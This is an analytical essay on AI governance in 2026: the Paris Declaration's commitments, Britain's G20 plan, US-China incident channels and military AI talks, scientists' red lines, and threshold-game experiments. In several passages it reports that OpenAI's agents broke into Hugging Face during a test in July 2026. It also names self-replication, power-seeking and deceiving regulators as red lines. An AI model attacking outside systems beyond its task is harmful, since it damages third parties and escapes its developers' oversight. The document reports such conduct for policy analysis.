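Two days later, on 23 September, the UN Security Council discussed AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed its members, the Associated Press reported. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), France's foreign minister looks back on the episode, which the magazine Le Grand Continent called unprecedented in its introduction to the piece.

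Unlike the other UN forums, the Council deals with international peace and security, so its members can discuss the military uses of AI that the General Assembly excluded from the work of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Council is also the only one of these forums that can adopt decisions binding every UN member. But each of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the Council can adopt one on AI only if the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both support it or at least let it pass.

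### Who signed the 2026 Paris Declaration

Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. They included Altman, Amodei, Bengio and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The US did not sign the resulting text. According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the text as the first declaration to include companies' own commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had made commitments in Seoul, but in a separate document that the leaders there only noted.

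The official lists of the Paris Declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, probably because the Declaration was open to new signatories.

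Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch one, and four civil society groups, among them SaferAI and Bengio's organisation LawZero. OpenAI signed alongside the company that its agents had attacked in July. Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), and xAI is on neither list.

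Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call signed in Paris. Germany, Singapore and Kenya are missing from both official lists, and so is the European Commission, which enforces the most demanding law on frontier models.

### What the signatories promised

**Testing.** Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The risks they name are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also recognise that the Network can help make test results comparable. Seven weeks earlier, five of the nine governments had demanded mandatory testing before release. The signatories drop that demand and instead commit to "strict compliance", at every stage of a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised.

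The effect of this depends on what each country's authorities require. Where they have set no standard, a company has nothing to comply with. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the US government, which mostly tests models by voluntary agreement, did not sign. European rules still apply to what these companies sell in Europe.

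**Outside evaluation.** Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support evaluation by qualified independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore keep this promise without changing its practices. The commitments leave out the Call's demand for sufficient access.

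Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is probably the most valuable new promise in the text, because a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Developers promise to have a way to stop a model, but not to use it in any particular circumstances. Under the Seoul commitments, companies said when they would stop but gave outsiders no way to check that they could or would. The new promise's words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded, which the developer cannot switch off.

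Developers acknowledge that open models carry the risk of "abliteration", in which someone alters a published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They say that any response should preserve the benefits of open models for research. The Bletchley signatories had avoided this subject. The acknowledgement does not commit the developers to anything, but it is notable coming from Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models.

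**Liability.** Governments recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. ABC Color, describing the French communiqué, says they committed to clarifying this, which goes further than the text they signed.

Liability could give developers a financial reason to buy safeguards. In an invented example, a developer can spend $50 million on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of an accident costing other people $10 billion. The safeguard prevents $100 million in expected harm, twice its price. If the developer would not have to pay for the accident, it saves $50 million by leaving the safeguard out, but if it would have to pay in full, it does better to buy it. Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because no company can pay out more than it has. Victims must also be able to sue a foreign developer, so the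 reference to harm across borders is important.

**Incident reporting.** The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential". They also recognise the value of a common way to classify incidents, and of companies and governments sharing timely information about serious ones, including early warning signs. But they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

July's attack shows why fast reporting matters. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. An alert sent directly to every developer whose agents might be responsible could have shortened that delay, but the Declaration sets no deadline for reporting. A British cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within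 24 hours, with fines for those that break its rules.

**Whistleblowers.** Governments commit to provide secure and confidential channels for employees and others with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks, who should be able to use them without fear of legal or professional retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could perhaps send a warning to Canada or Norway, but neither country could stop her employer from dismissing her. The promise is more useful to people who work in the countries that signed, including staff at Google DeepMind in London, even though Google did not sign.

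**A shared repository.** The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods, risk assessments and results. At Bletchley Park, governments had planned to share test results with one another when they could do so safely. A public repository would also serve universities and countries without a testing institute. Its usefulness will depend on who decides what is sensitive, which the text does not specify. The Network has not settled this for its own tests either.

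### How far the texts go beyond Bletchley

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Developers have a strong responsibility to test | Mandatory before release | National standards at every stage |
| **Outside evaluation** | Left to a separate understanding | Yes, with sufficient access | Where appropriate |
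| **Shutdown** | Nothing | Nothing | Developers commit to mechanisms |
| **Incidents** | Nothing | Shared reports of serious cases | Better reporting; a mechanism to be explored |
| **Liability** | Nothing | Nothing | Governments recognise a need for clear laws |
| **Whistleblowers** | Nothing | Nothing | Governments commit to safe channels |
| **Test results** | Nothing on publication | Nothing on publication | Public repository |
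| **Capability thresholds** | None | A possible institution would act on them | None |
| **Next date** | A meeting in 2024 | None | None |
| **Penalties** | None | None | None |

The Bletchley signatories mainly agreed to study the dangers together. In Paris, governments and companies agreed to build specific things. In a year, anyone will be able to check whether there is a public repository and whether a government has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The shutdown mechanisms will be harder to check without access to the companies.

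The Paris text is weaker on follow-up than Bletchley's. Most of the promises that governments kept after Bletchley Park specified who was responsible, and often a date. The Paris signatories did not say who would host the repository or write the common framework, and they set no dates. Libnanews observed that the French communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions, and the full text doesn't contain them either.

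Verification appears once in the Dutch and French versions, among the matters on which the signatories want "tangible and immediate results". The Canadian version, perhaps an earlier draft, omits the word from the same sentence. Neither version specifies who would verify what. The French safety group CeSIA said that the Declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted the absence of shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are accurate, because a signatory company could discover that its model had a very dangerous ability, disclose this as promised, and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

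The text is probably weaker because companies helped to agree it. The 20 governments behind the Call could demand mandatory tests because none of the signatories would have to take them. The companies' signatures are valuable because the companies control the models, but to get them the governments seem to have given up the two strongest words in the Call, "mandatory" and "sufficient".

### What an agreement can do without the United States and China

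The case against such an agreement follows from the two-state example. If only A and B can race, a promise of restraint by C, D and E changes nothing in the table. The signatory companies face a similar problem with Google and xAI, and competition could lead them to weaken their promises, as it did after Seoul.

The case for going ahead is stronger for some clauses than for others. A country that receives faster warnings of AI-enabled attacks can defend itself whatever the United States and China do. Whistleblower channels, the repository and much of the work on common tests are also useful regardless of what those two countries do. These measures benefit the countries that take part, so the temptation to race does not undermine them. They also give the United States and China something to join later. Common tests take time to agree, as the Network found, so it would help to finish them before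 a more difficult negotiation starts.

A coalition could also put pressure on the states that race. In the two-state example, any penalty above 1 would remove the temptation to race. That penalty could come from a treaty or from losing access to the coalition's markets. If the coalition admitted only models that had passed its tests, and access to its markets was worth more than 1 to each racing state, restraint would be the better choice for both.

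Nine countries are unlikely to have that much weight alone, but they might if the EU and the other supporters of the Call joined them. They would all have to be willing to do without the best models if the developers refused, and to expect a hostile response from Washington. A condition on sales would also do little about models that a company or an army uses only internally.

On balance, the Paris group can make its members somewhat safer and better informed, but it cannot slow the race unless it grows much larger or its American companies keep their promises even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Bessent's presence shows that the US government was willing to listen, but it isn't evidence that the US will join.

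### Britain's plan for the G20

The most substantial follow-up by 4 December came from Britain, which will preside over the G20 in 2027. Prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public.

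Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that AI capable of improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. None of the four principles would directly limit this kind of development, the danger Burnham emphasised most.

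He also cited a cyberattack that had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before. The government was treating it as AI-enabled, but investigators had not established who was responsible. In November, Britain's cyber security agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Some of that increase may have come from victims being more alert to AI and so more likely to report it.

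The British plan corrects one fault of the Paris text by giving a named institution a task and a deadline. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The compact would have to wait for the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Britain cannot simply go ahead without them as the Paris signatories did. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

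## The United States and China: separate forums and direct talks

The United States and China, whose support Britain needs for its compact, have held talks on AI since May 2024, with long interruptions. Both governments publish little about these talks, and some of the most striking results are known only from one side's account.

### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two countries opened a dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Chinese government reported an exchange of views on AI's risks and how to govern them, and used its account to promote the UN as the main channel for global governance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the US side, led by the White House's National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage security risks, while China also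 saw them as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as climate talks had been.

No second meeting followed under Biden. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises both governments to send senior officials together with real technical experts, a lesson drawn from the stalled talks in Geneva.

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one point when they met in Peru in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Pravda's Slovak report *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. China's account of the meeting also included this point. The promise required little of either government, since neither had proposed to let a machine decide. It also covers only the decision, so either country could still use AI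 to interpret the radar and satellite data a president would act on.

The talks resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries were worried about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs.

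On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

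Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a summit that produced the best-documented result of the talks so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which both provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

The two texts use different names for AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. The Chinese text still calls it AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to keep AI's development under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication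 channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### A channel for warnings

The strongest reason for an incident channel is that an accident could look like an attack. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments that deeply distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

The channel will work only as fast as developers detect incidents and report them to their own governments. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out only a week after the attack ended that its agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American computers and concluded that Washington had ordered it. A quick call from Washington could have prevented retaliation, but the US government would not have known to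 make it.

The mechanism does not work yet, as far as the public record shows. In mid-November, VOA (2026) cited a Reuters report that it was not yet operational and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can be quick, but it depends on who holds office and whether they are willing to talk to each other.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. An emergency line should probably be able to operate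 even when the regular meetings stop.

However the channel is designed, a government that used AI for a deliberate attack would have no reason to report it, and might use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident. Technical details will make warnings more credible, but they are also the information each side will least want to give.

### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

Bessent expected the next meeting to lead to the two countries exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

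The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), contains little about AI. It reports that Xi said both countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on subjects including farm products, energy and super intelligence. It does not mention test methods or any new rule.

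Back in Washington the next day, Trump and Bessent each claimed more. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), no one has explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent's claim was more specific. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. If his account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

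The evidence for it is weaker, however. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. The leaders did put other military matters in writing that day, agreeing in a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi may well have agreed in conversation on what Bessent described, but China has not publicly committed to it.

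The reported wording would also need much more detail before anyone could apply it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not settled which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. The wording might allow a general to approve a whole campaign and leave thousands of individual strikes to software, or it might require an officer to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target would have little control over the decision. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because satellites can count missile launchers but cannot show whether anyone considered a recommendation before accepting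 it.

### The forums each side builds

Each country is also gathering its own partners. In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration released its plan, *Winning the Race*. The Chinese plan covers safety as well as computing infrastructure, data, open-source models, technical standards and help for developing countries, and it supports the UN's work on AI. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

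These proposals are aimed at the countries that most want access to AI. Chinese companies publish many capable open models, which gives China something to offer them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. The proposed organisation is somewhat at odds with China's position that the UN should be the main channel. A body based in Shanghai would give China more influence over standards than it has in the General Assembly.

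The main American forum, Pax Silica, is meant instead to make its members less dependent on suppliers that could use that dependence to pressure them. The United States launched it with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea in December 2025. The six founders signed the San Francisco Declaration with India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom on 15 November 2026. The declaration covers sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge needed to make it, and the ports, energy systems and networks that AI supply chains rely on. Anews reports that the signatories also agreed to set up working groups, and that American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

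The signatories do not promise to test models or limit what they can do. They do make one promise that bears on safety, which is to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that threaten national security. A developer has no more control over a stolen model than over an open one. But the promise would help the United States compete with China equally well. A Chinese spokeswoman responded by criticising "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

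Six of the ten Pax Silica signatories also belong to the Network of testing institutes. They could connect the two efforts, for example by requiring partners that receive advanced chips to test the models they train on those chips. So far, the published descriptions of Pax Silica include no such condition.

### Chips, and rules for "the two of us"

The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips the day after the San Francisco Declaration and three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad without buying restricted hardware, and the new rules limit this remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip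 row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

Bessent sees no conflict between the controls and the talks. He argues that American companies need to keep their technological lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. There is also a reasonable safety argument for a lead, because a developer that is well ahead can stop for tests without being overtaken. But the leading American companies' closest competitors are mostly other American companies, so a lead over China would give them time for caution only if they agreed to use it that way or their government required them to.

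The controls also affect how China sees the talks. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological advantage. Trump gave this view some support when he promised safeguards with China and declared "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. In the two-state example, a government that expects a safety agreement to keep it in second place has less reason to sign, even if it fears the same disasters as its rival.

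Keeping chips out of the discussion probably made it easier to begin. It also prevents each side from offering what the other most wants, such as American chips or Chinese critical minerals. The separation may not last. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A new trade conflict could interrupt the AI talks, as the dispute over Taiwan interrupted military talks.

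American opposition to global rules is a different obstacle. The United States voted against appointing the UN Panel's members, and Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has said that guardrails with Xi would be for "the two of us". He seems to object mainly to rules that countries other than the United States and China help to write, which leaves room for an agreement between the two.

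An agreement between the United States and China could be more effective than a declaration with 90 signatories, because the two countries have authority over most frontier developers. But it would exclude countries that would share the harm from a disaster, including Britain, France and every state without an advanced AI company. China says it wants those countries included through the UN, so it would have to explain a private agreement to them.

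### What scientists have agreed

Researchers from the two countries have gone further on paper than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, have brought together scientists including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five "red lines". No AI system should:

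- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines

These are much closer to capability thresholds than anything in the governments' declarations. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that OpenAI's agents were at or near the fourth line two years later. The first line is less strict than it looks, since a company whose models help build their successors can say that its staff approved the work.

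At later meetings, participants turned to enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, they called for emergency plans, for developers to demonstrate that their models stay within the red lines, and for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to commit to red lines that others could verify. The statements show that Chinese and American scientists can agree on what an AI system must never do. They are weaker evidence of what governments would accept, because participants speak only for themselves and people who already worry about catastrophe are the most likely to attend.

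The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities drew on a wider group and is less demanding. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They built on the Safety Report and sorted research problems into three groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Participants could agree on what to study without committing to any limits, which helps explain the broad participation.

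The Singapore document also argues for cooperation between rivals. Competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information because they all benefit from it, and AI developers might do the same in some areas. The comparison works for accident reports, since knowing why a rival's aircraft crashed does not help a manufacturer build a faster one. It works less well for research, because a method for making an AI model safer may also make it more useful.

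### Which safety work rivals can share

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to cause harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects. Applying the same concerns to a wider set of activities gives roughly this picture:

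| Safety work | What both would gain | What could help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | Fewer accidents mistaken for attacks | Details of weak points in a model or its security |
| Methods of running and scoring tests | Comparable results | Little, if testers leave out dangerous questions |
| Tests of biological or hacking skills | Earlier signs of misuse | Material for training a model in those skills |
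| Training models to follow instructions | Fewer failures | Better commercial and military systems |
| Protecting model weights | Fewer thefts by criminals | A description of the defences to overcome |
| Verification methods | A way to check promises | Knowledge of data centres, if inspectors visit |

Methods for training models to follow instructions are the hardest kind of safety research to share. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. The technique then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A government that shared a successor to it would be sharing a way to make models more capable as well as safer.

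Experts in both countries want to start with narrower subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without formal negotiation. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. A Chinese scholar quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on evaluation, scenario exercises, shared terminology and communication about incidents. Tsinghua CISS takes its list of possible topics from the risk categories in the Safety Report and puts misuse by non-state groups first. Although the United States no longer backs the report, it has at least given negotiators a common way to divide up the subject.

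Misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists is a sensible place to begin because neither government gains from it. Cooperation is harder on cyberattacks than on biological weapons. Both states have their own hackers, so each may want to keep secret a vulnerability that it could use against the other.

An equal exchange of access to models would benefit China more than the United States, because many capable Chinese models are already open to any tester, while the most capable American ones are closed. Sharing test methods avoids this problem, since each country can run the same test on its own models, but each then has to trust the score the other reports.

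In the two-state example, shared safety work can make racing more attractive. Suppose it halves *h*, the harm from each state that races, from 2 to 1. If both states race anyway, each gets 4 instead of 2. But the net gain from racing, L − h, rises from 1 to 2, so stopping them would take a larger penalty. If *h* had been 4, both states would have held back and received 6 each. Halving it to 2 would make racing worthwhile, and they would end up with 2 each.

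The first case looks closer to the present because the race is already under way. If that is right, sharing is worthwhile. The second case is a reason to combine sharing with agreed limits, so that governments and companies do not offset the added safety by moving faster.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, at the Trump family's resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi plans to come. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the American hosts have reduced the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and emphasized deregulation, energy and AI innovation. That agenda leaves little room for common safety rules among G20 members, but the two leaders could use their own meeting to define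 the guardrails or open the incident channel.

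## Can shared science support coordinated rules?

If Trump and Xi do try to define their guardrails in Miami, their officials will need a common account of which AI systems are dangerous and why. The Safety Report and the UN Panel exist to provide one. Political scientists have theories about whether such an account would change what governments do, economists have run experiments on the question, and governments have decades of experience with ozone, acid rain and climate change.

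An assessment can correct a government that underestimates the harm from racing. It can also give governments common measures, so that they mean the same thing when they promise a cut or a limit.

Publishing the science can also help governments coordinate. Suppose two governments each have a secret study showing that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous, and each would hold back if it expected the other to. Neither knows about the other's study, so both go ahead. If they had read the same public report, and each knew that the other had read and believed it, they could both stop. The danger would then be what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that the others know, and so on.

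Common knowledge helps only if governments would hold back if they expected others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing whatever it expects its rival to do, so a public report on the payoffs would not change its choice.

In the IPCC's approval sessions, delegates watch each other accept every sentence, which creates common knowledge almost as a by-product. Governments have never approved the AI reports this way. A Chinese official cannot infer from the Safety Report that the US government accepts its findings, and since February 2026 has had some reason to suspect that it doesn't.

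### Why governments listen to some experts

Haas (1992) traced some international agreements to "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project that they expect to improve human welfare.

Officials who face a technical problem may not know what their own country's interests are, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain the problem's causes and likely consequences, and the officials use this to work out what they want. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments' aims tend to converge. Specialists who take jobs in ministries and international secretariats can make this effect last, even after the balance of power that allowed the first agreement has changed.

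Haas did not think knowledge replaces power. One study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists, often one case at a time. This calls for caution, because researchers are probably more likely to write about experts who changed a treaty than about experts who were ignored.

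AI researchers only partly fit the definition. The staff of the testing institutes have begun to agree on standards of evidence, and the scientists who drew up the "red lines" in Beijing share values and a project. But the field as a whole disagrees about what causes the gravest dangers and whether they are real. A government can therefore pick the experts who support the policy it already prefers.

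Governments may also ignore experts even when they agree. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues concluded that efforts to link science to action work better when they make the information salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. *From regional climate models to usable information* describes information as salient if it is relevant to the decisions people face, credible if it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if its producers worked fairly and took account of different people's values and interests.

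*Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, treats these qualities as judgements that different audiences make, and describes tensions between the qualities. Government nominees on a panel may reassure a minister in Nairobi but make an engineer in San Francisco suspect political interference. A company's safety team would find a report on this month's models most relevant, but a panel of 40 people drawn from every region cannot agree on one that quickly.

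The distinction also helps explain American opposition to the UN Panel. The US delegate objected that AI was not the UN's business, a complaint about legitimacy that better evidence would not resolve.

### A game with a danger point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) examined what governments might do once they believe a scientific assessment. They used a game in which disaster occurs if a group does too little to prevent it. They had the climate in mind but did not mention it to the players, to avoid biasing them. The same problem arises with fish stocks, antibiotics and other dangers that set in past a certain point.

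Ten players each start with €31. Each player can spend up to €11 of this on poker chips for a common pool, buying up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each chip in the pool pays every player €0.05. If the pool falls short of a threshold, every player loses €15.

Without the threshold, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and earns the group €0.50, but only €0.05 of that goes to the buyer, so nobody would have a selfish reason to buy one.

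If the threshold is exactly 150 chips, each player's fair share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which costs €6. If all ten players buy their share, each receives €7.50 from the pool and finishes with 31 − 6 + 7.50 = €32.50. A player who buys nothing while the other nine buy their share saves €6, but the pool stops at 135 chips, short of the threshold, and she finishes with 31 + 6.75 − 15 = €22.75. She ends up €9.75 worse off even if nobody catches her. Everyone buying their share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only her own choice.

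In a second equilibrium, nobody buys anything, because one player's 20 chips cannot reach 150. Players need to be confident that the others will contribute, and promises and common knowledge help give them that confidence.

The exact size of the loss matters little here, because a player would gain by cheating only if the loss fell below €5.25. A player who knows only that she would lose between €10 and €20 still does better by contributing.

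Uncertainty about the threshold, by contrast, can put the group back in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Each chip in that range lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 1% of €15, or €0.15, to each player, plus the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore gives its buyer €0.20 for €1, but it gives the ten players €2 in total, so they would do best as a group to buy all 200. But if nine players buy 20 chips each, the tenth can buy only her ten cheap ones, saving €10 and giving up just €2 in expected winnings, and every other player has the same incentive.

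The same calculation gives a general rule. Let *X* be the loss, *R* the width of the range in which the threshold might lie, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* the amount each chip pays every player. The chip is worth buying for selfish reasons if X/R + b is at least *c*, or in other words if

R ≤ X / (c − b).

With the numbers above, the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Cooperation can be self-enforcing if the players can narrow the threshold down to a range smaller than that.

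Barrett and Dannenberg tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, using four versions of the game with ten groups each. The students practised five times with changing partners, then played once for real money. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither the proposal nor the pledge was binding. A computerised wheel chose any uncertain values at the end.

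| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10–20) | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100–200) | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two failures a single player had badly broken a pledge. With an uncertain threshold, the students proposed more but contributed about half as much as those who knew the threshold. Most bought fewer chips than they had pledged, and many said afterwards that their pledge was meant to encourage others. Only about a tenth said they had strongly trusted the other players to keep their word, compared with about half when the threshold was known. They still bought more chips than the theory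 predicted, which was that purely selfish players would buy none.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the dividing line of 15.8. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups guaranteed they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. These results match the theory more closely than is usual in economics.

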